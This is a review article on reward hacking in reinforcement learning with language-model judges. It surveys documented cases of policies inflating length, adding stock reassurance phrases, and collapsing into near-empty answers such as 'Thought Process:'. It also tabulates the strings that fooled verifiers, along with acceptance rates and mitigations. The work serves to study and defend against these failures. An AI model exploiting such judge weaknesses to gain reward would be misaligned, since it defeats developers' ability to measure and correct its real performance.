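# Reward hacking by models trained against language-model judges: the documented cases

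## How a language model's verdict becomes a training reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of examples to copy. The model produces an output, a scoring procedure assigns it a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. Developers use this method after a large language model's initial training on text, to make it better at mathematics, programming, conversation and writing. The scorer is often a second language model, called the judge, and the model being trained is called the policy.

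Language-model judges make mistakes, and reinforcement learning reinforces any behavior they mistakenly score highly. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier reports of policies that learned from a judge's scores to write longer answers, praise their own work or adopt a flattering tone. This is reward hacking, in which the training score rises without a matching improvement in the work. Distinguishing it from ordinary progress requires some knowledge of how a verdict changes the policy and a second measure of quality to compare with the judge's scores.

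### The training loop

A training step begins with a prompt, such as a mathematics problem. The policy writes several answers, which differ because it picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random. The scoring procedure gives each answer a reward. The algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights slightly to make the tokens in well-scored answers more likely and those in the others less likely, and the next step starts from the changed policy. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek on its reasoning models, reports that each step used 32 questions with 16 answers apiece, and that the first model, R1-Zero, went through 10,400 steps. That makes more than five million scored answers, far too many for people to read.

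The training algorithm receives only the numerical reward, so it reinforces an answer that was rewarded because of a flaw in the scoring exactly as it would a good answer with the same reward.

Developers therefore tend to use a fixed rule where one exists. To train R1-Zero, DeepSeek used a program that compared final answers to mathematics problems with the known results and ran code against test cases. It kept neural reward models (trained networks that output a score) out of this reasoning training because it had seen models hack them in large runs and because retraining them is expensive. But *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that rule-based checkers work only where there is a correct answer or a precise specification. Neither exists for a short story or a reply to a worried patient.

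A rule can also reject a correct answer, because the same quantity can be written in many ways. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an openly released model, compared a rule-based mathematics checker with model-based verifiers on science and mathematics tasks. Training with the verifiers gave results 2.0% better on average over 450 steps. The finished system used rules for logic, code and instruction following, and verifiers for science and mathematics. For tasks with no checkable result, it used a judge that compares answers.

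*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) divides tasks in a similar way. Rules and test cases score the tasks that are easy to verify, and a judge that writes out its evaluation, guided by a list of criteria, scores the rest. The policy network itself serves as the judge, and reinforcement learning trains it for both jobs. DeepSeek credits this design with very robust scoring. An obvious risk of using one network for both jobs is that its answers and verdicts may contain the same errors.

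### Kinds of judge

The information a judge receives besides the prompt and the answer makes a large difference. Some judges get a reference answer, a known correct solution, and need only decide whether the policy's answer agrees with it. A judge that only decides whether an answer is correct is called a verifier. This is the narrowest job a judge can have, but later cases show that verifiers can still get it badly wrong.

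Other judges get a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for the prompt. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the resulting reward as a weighted sum:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer, *c<sub>k</sub>* one criterion, *w<sub>k</sub>* its weight and *s* the judge's score on that criterion. If a rubric has three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets only the first and last earns 7 points out of 10, whatever else it contains. Liu and colleagues warn that a rubric that omits an important requirement can mislead even when the judge's written feedback reads well.

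A judge with neither a reference answer nor a rubric has to rely on what it learned in training. If it could not solve the problem itself, it may have little basis for its verdict except how the answer looks.

Judges also differ in the form of their verdicts. A pointwise judge scores one answer at a time, a pairwise judge picks the better of two, and a listwise judge ranks several. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes a training method that allows all three, with or without a reference answer. The pairwise judge in *Step 3.5 Flash* compares each new answer with a fixed opponent and turns the win rate into the reward. Its developers built a length penalty into that judge to stop answers from getting longer during training.

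A discriminative judge outputs its verdict directly, usually as a single number from a small layer that replaces the language model's next-token predictor. A generative judge first writes text, often a chain of reasoning, and then gives its verdict. Liu and colleagues find that generative judges typically do better than discriminative ones built on the same model in some reasoning tasks, especially at picking the best of several finished answers. Generative judges are slower and cost more to run. Picking among finished answers is also an easier test for a judge than training, because the policy that wrote them has not adapted to the judge.

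### Direct verdicts and fitted reward models

There are two ways to use a language model's opinion in training, and Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) tried both in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, whereas RLHF uses human feedback.

In the first method, a language model compares pairs of answers before the policy's training starts. Lee and colleagues recorded the probabilities the model gave to "1" and "2" as the better answer. Because the order of the answers biased the result, they repeated each comparison with the order swapped and averaged the two. They then fitted a separate reward model to these preferences and used it to compute the policy's reward during training, with no further use of the original language model.

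The second route skips the fitted model. The judge rates each new answer from 1 to 10 while training runs. Lee and colleagues took the probability of each of the ten ratings and computed the average,

$$s(y|x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i|y,x)$$

so that a judge split evenly between 7 and 8 gives 7.5. They then rescaled the result to lie between −1 and 1. The names for these routes vary: *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, keeps "RLAIF" for the second, which Lee and colleagues call direct RLAIF.

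A policy that hacks a fitted reward model may be exploiting a preference of the original language model or an error introduced when the developers fitted the reward model. The reward model also becomes outdated during training, because it learned from the early policy's answers and the policy's later answers resemble them less and less. Scoring answers directly with the judge avoids this second problem, but every bias of the judge then affects the reward directly.

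Training on AI feedback sometimes leads to reward hacking, but it often works, as judged by people. Human raters preferred summaries from the directly trained policy 74% of the time over those from a baseline without reinforcement learning, and 60% of the time over those from a policy trained on a fitted reward model, with a labelling model of the same size.

*DeepSeek-R1* took the first route for helpfulness, and its developers guarded against several known biases. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, judged each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order. The developers kept only pairs with a clear difference in score and matched the lengths of preferred and rejected answers across the data, which left 66,000 pairs. Even so, they used the preference-based reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

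### A group of eight answers

Many of the documented cases use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO scores a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each with the rest. The result of the comparison is the advantage, the number that decides how strongly the update reinforces or suppresses an answer:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

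Suppose a verifier gives 1 to answers it accepts and 0 to answers it rejects, and the policy writes eight answers. If the verifier accepts one, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.331. The accepted answer gets an advantage of 0.875 / 0.331, about 2.65. If the verifier accepts seven, the standard deviation is the same, but each accepted answer gets an advantage of only 0.125 / 0.331, about 0.38.

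| Accepted, out of eight | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | 0.38 | −2.65 |

These figures use the population standard deviation, which divides by the size of the group, as in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). Dividing by seven instead of eight would change 2.65 to 2.47. When the verifier accepts all eight answers or none, every reward equals the mean, so the policy learns nothing from that group.

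Suppose the single accepted answer is an empty one that the verifier passed by mistake, and the seven rejected answers are honest attempts that failed. The empty answer gets an advantage of 2.65, and training makes every honest attempt less likely. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) saw exploitation only on hard prompts, where groups like this one are common. The objective in *DeepSeekMath* also averages over the tokens of an answer, so a very short answer concentrates its advantage on a few tokens.

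Graded scores soften the effect less than one might expect. Suppose a judge gives seven answers 7.0 out of 10 and the eighth 7.1, because the eighth ends with a phrase that slightly raises the judge's scores. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale, so the eighth answer again gets 2.65, as much as the only correct answer in a group of wrong ones. In practice, other differences between the answers would dilute the signal, but a small, consistent preference can still add up over thousands of groups.

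The KL penalty is one way to restrain the policy during training. It lowers the training objective as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually an earlier version of the policy, so it slows useful changes along with harmful ones. The coefficient that sets its strength was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*, where the developers also replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps.

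### When a rising score counts as reward hacking

Wang and colleagues treat a judge's score as a sum of three parts: the true quality of the answer, a bias term and random noise. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the average bias term while true quality stays flat or falls. Nobody can apply this definition directly, because true quality is usually unobservable.

In practice, reward hacking can be defined by substituting an independent check, a measure the policy isn't trained on, for true quality. A policy is reward hacking when its training score rises but its score on the check falls or doesn't rise to match. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a study of mathematics verifiers, applies this test by plotting the training reward against a more trustworthy "oracle" reward and looking for the point where they diverge. How strongly such a gap indicates reward hacking depends on how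 reliable the check is.

An exact rule is the hardest check to dispute. It can show that final answers became less accurate while the judge's score rose. It doesn't measure qualities the rule doesn't cover, and a decline on a rule from a different task needs careful interpretation. *DeepSeek-R1* illustrates reward hacking with a run in which the helpfulness reward rose while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, declined. Because the reward was for helpfulness and the check was for programming, some of the decline could be lost skill in a neglected subject, which can happen without any flaw in the judge.

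Checking open-ended answers requires another judge, preferably a stronger one or a panel. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robot policies, recommends scoring the same outputs with both the training verifier and a panel that the policy never trained on. A policy that only learned to satisfy its own verifier should fail the panel's scoring. This check may miss the problem if the second judge shares the first one's preferences. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a policy that learned to use particular words that earned a bonus. It scored 27.3 on a strict instruction-following benchmark, against 33.3 for a policy trained without the bonus. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, it scored higher than the other policy, 9.5 against 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that hacked answers can happen to suit the comparing model.

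Human ratings are the closest measure of whether most of these systems do what they are meant to do, but raters are expensive, so they usually see only a small sample. They also have biases. Lee and colleagues noticed that their trained policies wrote longer answers, which might have swayed the raters, and checked that the policies' advantage remained after correcting for length. Raters may also miss a confidently stated mistake in a subject they don't know.

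Any check needs the right baseline. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics, Wang and colleagues measured a score of 42.8 for the starting policy, 44.4 after training with the bonus for particular words, and 47.4 after the same training without the bonus. A comparison with only the starting policy would have shown a gain of 1.6 points and missed that the bonus lowered the final score by 3.0 points.

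### Static tests and training runs

An easier way to look for flaws is to give the judge a fixed set of answers, including wrong or empty ones, and count its errors. This measures the judge's static accuracy and its false-positive rate, the share of bad answers that it accepts. Such a test can prove that a flaw exists, and it isolates the judge from the rest of training. But it is weaker evidence of reward hacking, because it can either overstate or understate how much a model would exploit the judge during training.

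A static test of a judge can raise a false alarm, since a policy may never write the answer that fools the judge. Lyu and colleagues note that static tests find judges accepting a lone opening brace, but do not show which flaw a policy will find. Wang and colleagues planted a known bias in the reward in eight separate settings and trained a small policy in each. Reward hacking appeared in six. In the other two, one with a bonus for blessing phrases and one with a bonus for a particular format, the policy did not exploit the bias, probably because it so rarely produced the rewarded pattern.

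It is more worrying when a test on a fixed set of answers understates a verifier's errors than when it overstates them. The set contains answers that the researcher chose or an earlier model wrote, while training keeps producing new answers and favours those that score well. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, cites a verifier without reference answers that accepted 32% of a weaker model's wrong answers. The same verifier accepted 83% of a stronger model's wrong answers. The review concludes that static tests may understate how often a policy finds exploitable errors, but adds that nobody has yet measured this directly in reinforcement learning.

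A training run is limited evidence because it involves a particular policy, judge and set of prompts. If no reward hacking appears, the judge may still be exploitable. Wang and colleagues saw none in two of their settings, but they think it might have appeared with many more training steps.

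## Stock phrases and growing length in training from AI feedback

*Constitutional AI* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, contains an early description of a policy that picked up stock phrases from AI feedback. To train a conversational model to avoid harmful answers without human labels on harmfulness, Anthropic's researchers wrote 16 principles. They then had a language model choose between two answers in a multiple-choice question, using one principle drawn at random. The probabilities it assigned to the two options became the label. The researchers trained a preference model (a reward model trained on comparisons) on 182,831 of these AI labels and 135,296 human labels on helpfulness. AI therefore labeled about 57% of the comparisons, including all of those on harmlessness.

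Policies trained for too long became overly harsh with people who asked harmful questions, or added a stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies. When a user asked whether white people are superior to other races, the policy rejected the idea and then assured the user of their worth. Such reassurance would suit someone in distress, but it probably spread because it also slightly raised the preference model's score in conversations where it was out of place.

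The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory answers, and they found that labelling with all 16 principles gave more robust scores than using one throughout. When the labelling model reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and policies trained on those labels gave more extreme answers. The researchers therefore limited the probabilities, and a range of 40% to 60% worked better than 20% to 80%.

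A likely reason is that less confident labels teach the preference model smaller gaps between scores. The model normally converts the gap between two scores into a probability with the logistic function, so a label of *p* trains it toward a gap of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). That gap is 4.6 for a label of 0.99 but only 0.4 for a label of 0.6. The same answer still scores higher, but the policy gains much less by exaggerating the qualities that made it preferred.

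Anthropic reports these improvements as qualitative impressions, without counting the stock phrases before and after. It is also unclear whether the labelling model strongly favoured responses containing the phrases or the preference model trained on its labels exaggerated a weaker preference. Anthropic's earlier work had found that preference models were less well calibrated at higher scores, and training pushes the policy toward responses that receive those scores.

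### Self-judging models that wrote longer answers

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) used one model, based on Llama 2 70B, as both policy and judge. The model wrote four answers to each prompt and scored each one three times on a five-point scale. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores formed a pair for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a policy on such pairs without a separate reward model. The resulting model then wrote and scored the answers for the next round.

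Over the two rounds, the average length of answers on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 prompts, rose from 1,092 to 1,552 and then to 2,552. The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. The researchers also preferred the later models in a blind comparison on 50 prompts, so some of the improvement may be real. They acknowledge that length may have affected the results and leave open whether reward hacking occurred.

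Over the same rounds, the judge's agreement with human rankings of pairs rose from 78.7% to 81.7%. Those rankings covered a fixed set of human-written answers, not the policy's increasingly long ones.

A follow-up paper, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), attributes the growth to the judge's preference for long answers and uses length as well as score to choose preference pairs. It treats answers with scores near the best as equally good and picks the shortest as the preferred answer. Among those near the worst, it picks the longest as the rejected answer. A parameter ρ sets the width of each group as a fraction of the score range. If the scores run from 2.8 to 4.8 and ρ is 0.4, the upper group covers 4.0 to 4.8 and the lower group 2.8 to 3.6.

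The researchers repeated the older self-rewarding method on Llama 3 8B and varied the length control in the last of four rounds:

| Length control in the last round | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.1% | 34.7% | 2,063 |
| ρ = 0.1 | 35.4% | 35.5% | 2,005 |
| ρ = 0.3 | 32.0% | 35.8% | 1,806 |

Stronger length control lowered the ordinary win rate by four points but raised the corrected one by about one point. The evaluator, GPT-4, apparently favoured longer answers too, so a developer who looked only at the ordinary win rate would have concluded that length control made the model worse. With length control in every round, the new method raised the corrected win rate from 22.9% to 39.4%, while answers grew only from 1,899 to 2,003 characters. *SERL* (2025), a later self-judging method, also controls length by giving shorter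 winning answers a larger reward.

### How a small preference compounds

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls the exploitation of writing style, and especially of length, the most common form of reward hacking. A judge doesn't need a strong preference for this to happen. When a KL penalty of strength β holds a policy near a reference model, the policy that maximizes the training objective has a known form, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use in their analysis:

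$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here π<sub>ref</sub> is the reference model and *R* the reward. Suppose the reward includes a bonus *k* for every token and otherwise doesn't depend on length. If answer lengths follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the formula moves the average length by *k*σ²/β. A bonus of 0.01 per 100 tokens, a standard deviation of 200 tokens and a β of 0.04 give a shift of 100 tokens. If the developers then use this wordier policy as the new reference model, the next round adds another 100. Later shifts are larger if lengths also vary more as answers get longer, because doubling σ quadruples the shift.

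A stock phrase raises an answer's score mostly the first time it appears, but the policy can keep raising the score by writing longer answers until it reaches the maximum output length or the judge starts to mark long answers down.

*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) shows how closely a policy can follow a length preference left in its reward. The researchers wanted to use a critic's score as the reward for mathematics, but the score favoured short answers, so they trained policies with four levels of correction, including none. Without correction, answers became 35.2% shorter. As the correction grew stronger, length changed by −4.2%, +12.8% and finally +33.6%, where answers ran into the maximum length. The full correction had left a reward that favoured long answers, and the policy followed that preference too.

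Answers can grow longer during training even when the judge isn't biased. A rubric can lengthen them by rewarding each extra item covered, and the training algorithm can lengthen them on its own. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of work on code quality, cites a finding that GRPO lengthens answers, especially incorrect ones. The original GRPO objective averages over an answer's tokens, so it penalizes each token of a wrong answer less when the answer is long. With an advantage of −1, each token has a weight of −0.01 in a wrong 100-token answer but only −0.001 in a wrong 1,000-token answer. A second run with the same algorithm and an exact rule as the reward would help separate this effect from the judge's.

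### Length bias in the training of MiniMax-M1

The Chinese company MiniMax had the same problem with a much larger model. *MiniMax-M1* (June 2025) describes a reasoning model with 456 billion parameters, whose reinforcement learning took three weeks on 512 processors. Rules scored its mathematics, logic and programming tasks, and a generative reward model scored another 25,000 tasks. When a task had a correct answer, this judge graded how closely the policy's answer agreed with it on a five-grade scale. For creative writing and other open-ended tasks, it compared the policy's answer with a good reference answer and returned −1, 0 or 1.

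MiniMax had tested its judges against human annotations and checked that their verdicts stayed the same when it swapped the order of the answers. The judges still preferred longer outputs to concise ones that might have been better, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. The team trained the judges on answers of more varied length and quality, added adversarial examples and refined the architecture. These measures and the accompanying offline tests often failed to prevent length bias once reinforcement learning began. The compounding described above is one possible explanation.

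MiniMax then monitored training for outputs that grew longer and earned more reward without any gain in task success or depth of reasoning. When the team detected this pattern, it immediately recalibrated the judge. It also reshaped, clipped and normalized the rewards to reduce the influence of extreme scores.

The company calls this approach vital but doesn't report how strongly the judges preferred length, what thresholds triggered a recalibration, how many recalibrations there were, what they changed or how they affected the policy, so nobody can check the claim. Without a comparison run, nobody can separate the benefit of monitoring from that of the changes to the rewards. The case is better evidence that offline tests can miss a length bias than that online monitoring removes one.

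MiniMax could not simply penalize length, because it wanted longer reasoning on hard problems. It raised the output limit in stages from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens, and accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 83.3% to 86.0%. A rule can check whether extra tokens helped on a mathematics problem, but "task success" on a short story may be little more than the judge's opinion again. This kind of monitoring therefore works least well on tasks like creative writing, which most need a judge.

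### Separating padding from useful length

One test for padding changes an answer's length but not its correctness. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran this test on five reward models in *One Bias After Another*, using school mathematics problems. Each problem had an incorrect answer, a concise correct answer and a wordier version of the correct answer, averaging 184, 171 and 477 words respectively. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or wordy, but none of the five did.

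This test can detect a biased scorer, but it can't show whether a particular policy's longer answers are better. To check that, developers can train a second policy with its length held down and measure how much of the improvement remains. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that ordinary GRPO doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on Arena-Hard, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A policy trained with GR³, which rescales rewards by length, averaged 1,178 tokens and still improved its score from 77.2 to 92.8. The paper reports gains at least comparable to those of ordinary GRPO, so most of the added text was probably padding, at least as judged by the model that scored the benchmark.

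The result depends on how length is controlled. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, compared several methods on Qwen3-4B, each of which cut about a third of the tokens that a policy trained without length control produced:

| Training | Average score on three benchmarks | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.5 | 3,792 |
| No length control | 32.0 | 4,207 |
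| GR³ | 29.2 | 2,824 |
| GRLC, from Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano | 29.1 | 2,877 |
| QGLAS, their own method | 32.3 | 2,845 |

GR³ and GRLC lost about a quarter of the improvement, and QGLAS lost none. Weng and colleagues attribute the difference to when each method accounts for length. Suppose an answer of ordinary length scores 0.02 above its group's average, and bonuses for shorter answers raise that average by 0.03. The answer is now 0.01 below average, so training makes it less likely, although it was better than average and received no penalty. When Weng and colleagues applied GR³ to stored groups of answers with graded scores, 11.7% of the advantages changed sign, compared with only 0.3% when they reduced the same scores to pass or fail. QGLAS first calculates each advantage from quality alone, then adds a bonus only for shorter answers that are already above average.

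These token counts include the policy's reasoning as well as the visible answer, so a reader may notice less of a change than the table suggests. Removing excess length also doesn't fix every problem. Training a second model, GLM-4.7-Flash, without length control raised its creative-writing score, as judged by GPT-4.1, from 47.5 to 80.6, but lowered its score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, from 53.0 to 40.1. With QGLAS, the IFBench score was 39.0, so the loss of precision had some cause other than long answers.

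### Corrections that create new biases

The five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested erred in different directions on length. The oldest favoured wordy answers. It usually picked the correct answer over an incorrect one when the correct answer was wordy, but did no better than chance when the two had similar lengths. Several newer models penalized wordiness and could prefer a concise wrong answer to a wordy correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think such efforts can introduce the opposite bias.

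Fein and colleagues reduced the bias in both directions by editing the reward models' internal activations. They found the direction in those activations that separates wordy from concise correct answers and removed the component along it, without lowering accuracy on the concise answers. All five reward models are discriminative, and the length test used fixed answers, so the result may not hold for a generative judge or a long training run.

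Lamparth and colleagues did train a policy, with a simpler correction that subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens. They trained Llama 3.2 3B using GRPO and one of the same reward models. The penalty shortened answers, but the policy also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions, while its multiple-choice accuracy held steady. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. The pattern held across four random seeds. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, in which removing one bias leads the policy to exploit another.

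The reward model may have encouraged the confidence. In the tests by Fein and colleagues, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer included an expression of uncertainty. A simpler explanation is that phrases such as "I'm not sure" use up tokens, so a policy penalized for length may drop them first. Both could be true, and the experiment does not distinguish between them. A developer who checked only length would have considered the penalty a success.

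Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published attempts to correct biases in preference training and found that none reported enough evidence to show it had removed a bias rather than moved it elsewhere. They recommend testing a correction on answers from policies optimized against the corrected reward, and measuring correctness, confidence and flattery as well as length.

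## Training that collapsed into near-empty answers such as "Solution"

A policy can also raise its score by writing almost nothing. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that ended this way even though the judge had the correct answer in its prompt. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, an openly released model, trained on 30,000 questions collected from the web. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much larger model from the same family. It received the question, a reference answer and the policy's answer, and had to decide whether the two answers agreed. The reward was 1 for a YES and 0 for a NO.

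During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the policy's KL divergence from its starting point rose sharply. Zhao and colleagues then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. It responded to 94.3% of them with only "Thought Process:" and to another 3.0% with only "Let's solve this problem step by step." Neither phrase answers a question, but the judge marked about 90% of the policy's responses correct.

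The run included a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, which was too weak to prevent this. Suppose the starting model would write only "Thought Process:" once in 10,000 answers. A policy that always writes it has a KL divergence of ln(10,000), about 9.2, so the penalty is about 0.09. If the judge accepts the phrase 90% of the time, the policy still earns about 0.81 per answer. An honest policy that had not moved from its starting point would need the judge to accept 81% of its answers to do as well. (The run also normalized its rewards, which this calculation ignores.)

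Scorers that don't write a verdict in words can cause the same collapse. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes training Qwen2.5-7B on scores from a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. Qwen2.5-7B collapsed around iteration 30 and then wrote empty answers or a pair of line breaks. With another reward model, the empty answers disappeared, but Qwen2.5-7B still hacked the reward by putting its whole solution into one long step.

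### Ten strings submitted as answers

The collapse led Zhao and colleagues to test whether other judges had the same flaw. They submitted each of ten strings as the complete answer to every question in five datasets. The strings were a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and the words for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. Two datasets cover general subjects, and three contain mathematics problems: GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (high-school problems) and AIME (a difficult competition). The prompt for general-purpose judges included an instruction to reply NO if a solution was unclear or incomplete, so every YES was an error.

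On the multi-subject dataset, Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Thought process:" 67.0% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4o 28.9% and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet 0.5%. But the ranking of the judges changed from one dataset to another, as their average false-positive rates over the ten strings show:

| Judge | Multi-subject | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 76.6% | 83.4% | 87.7% | 89.1% |
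| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 62.3% | 87.6% | 78.7% | 54.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.2% | 12.8% | 22.1% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 20.2% | 21.5% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 4.8% | 17.6% | 6.3% | 0.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 2.6% | 4.7% | 25.6% | 28.2% |

Claude 4 Sonnet seemed almost immune to such strings on the multi-subject questions, but on MATH it accepted a blank space as the answer to 57.7% of the problems. All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and a 2026 audit has since tried such strings on newer ones.

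A judge's average acceptance rate across strings can also be misleading. General-Verifier, a model built to check answers, accepted "Thought process:" for 87.0% of AIME problems but "Solution" for only 0.1%. A policy can exploit a judge with a single string, so the string accepted most often matters more than the average, provided the policy is likely to write it.

These judges agreed closely with human labels on ordinary answers. Five of the researchers labelled 500 answers from a Qwen model by majority vote, and the team measured each judge's agreement with those labels using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-4o scored 0.90, and Qwen2.5-72B, the judge from the collapsed run, scored 0.88.

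### Judges that may have solved the problem themselves

Larger judges weren't reliably safer. Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The smallest accepted the fewest strings, but it agreed with human labels too little to be useful as a judge (kappa of 0.10). The models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters accepted many more strings. The acceptance rate was low again at 7 and 14 billion and rose at 32 and 72 billion.

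The researchers suggest that the largest judges solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the policy's. If the judge's solution is right, it matches the reference, and the judge outputs YES whatever the policy wrote. The researchers had occasionally seen Claude 4 do this.

To test the idea, they removed the question from the prompt, which left the judge with nothing to solve. In a separate test, they asked judges to reason step by step before the verdict and took the majority of five verdicts. The table gives average false-positive rates over the ten strings:

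| Judge and dataset | Standard prompt | No question | Reasoning and voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, multi-subject | 51.4% | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, NaturalReasoning | 62.3% | 50.1% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, GSM8K | 87.6% | 0.0% | 95.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH | 78.7% | 2.8% | 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, AIME | 54.0% | 0.0% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 12.8% | 0.7% | 87.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 22.1% | 6.1% | 51.6% |

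Removing the question nearly eliminated the errors in mathematics, as the explanation predicts. It helped much less on NaturalReasoning, where the questions are open-ended and the reference answers are often long, so many of the errors there must have another cause. The explanation also fits some other judges poorly. Llama 3 8B accepted the strings for 82.0% of AIME problems on average, even though it is far too weak to solve most of them.

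Removing the question is a practical fix in mathematics, where a judge can often compare two final answers without it. Zhao and colleagues advise caution in other subjects, because a judge may need the question to decide whether two differently worded explanations agree.

Reasoning and voting helped on some datasets and made results much worse on others. The rise on GSM8K would make sense if the judges were solving the problems themselves, since reasoning gives a judge more room to reach the reference answer. Voting corrects only occasional errors. If a judge accepts a string 80% of the time, the majority of five independent verdicts accepts it 94% of the time. The experiment combined the two techniques, so it can't show how much each contributed.

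### Retraining a judge on truncated answers

Blocking the ten strings would not be enough, because similar phrases also fool judges. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million short texts for close matches to their strings. GPT-4o marked one of these matches, "Let's do this step by step.", as correct on 50.0% of GSM8K problems.

They therefore retrained the judge, starting with an existing dataset of 160,000 examples, each with a question, a reference answer, a policy's answer and a label from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. They then sampled 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini solve them step by step, and kept only the first sentence of each solution. A typical truncated answer was just a statement that the solver needs to find two sets and their intersection. They labelled all 20,000 truncated answers wrong and added them to the dataset. The added answers included none of the ten test strings.

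Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the combined data produced a judge called Master-RM, which accepted the ten strings 0.1% of the time on average. The highest rate for any string on any dataset was 2.9%. Master-RM's kappa with human labels was 0.90, the same as GPT-4o's, so it wasn't avoiding false positives by rejecting everything. A 32-billion-parameter version had an average false-positive rate of 0.8% and a kappa of 0.87.

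Most of the improvement came from ordinary training in comparing answers rather than from the truncated answers. An earlier judge, trained from the same starting model on only the original 160,000 examples, had an average false-positive rate of 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the starting model itself. The truncated answers mattered more for the worst cases, since the earlier judge still accepted a blank space for 11.5% of NaturalReasoning questions.

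Zhao and colleagues conclude that Master-RM is safe to use as a training judge, but they tested it only on fixed answers and trained no policy against it. They also left testing of phrases from the end of an answer, such as claims to have verified the result, for future work.

### New strings against the retrained judge

*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) tested Master-RM and nine other judges on a much larger collection of short strings that a language model could plausibly write. It counted a judge as fooled on a problem if any of the strings got a YES. By this count, the strings fooled six general-purpose judges on more than 90% of problems in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset.

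This count overstates the risk from any one string. On MATH, at least one of 936 strings fooled Llama-3.3-70B on 99.85% of problems, but the most effective string fooled it on only 32.7%. However, Qwen3-30B, a newer judge, accepted the single string "Okay," as the answer to 87% of GSM8K problems.

Master-RM did far better than the general-purpose judges. It wrongly accepted the new strings on 2.3% of AIME and multi-subject problems, 8.9% of GSM8K problems and 9.6% of MATH problems, compared with at most 0.02% on any dataset for the original ten strings. When Li and colleagues added the strings to the end of a wrong solution instead of submitting them alone, Master-RM accepted none across 200 problems. The retraining therefore generalized well beyond the original ten strings, although not completely. The new strings came from attacks on other models, and strings chosen to fool Master-RM itself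 might work better.

### Twenty runs with and without a retrained judge

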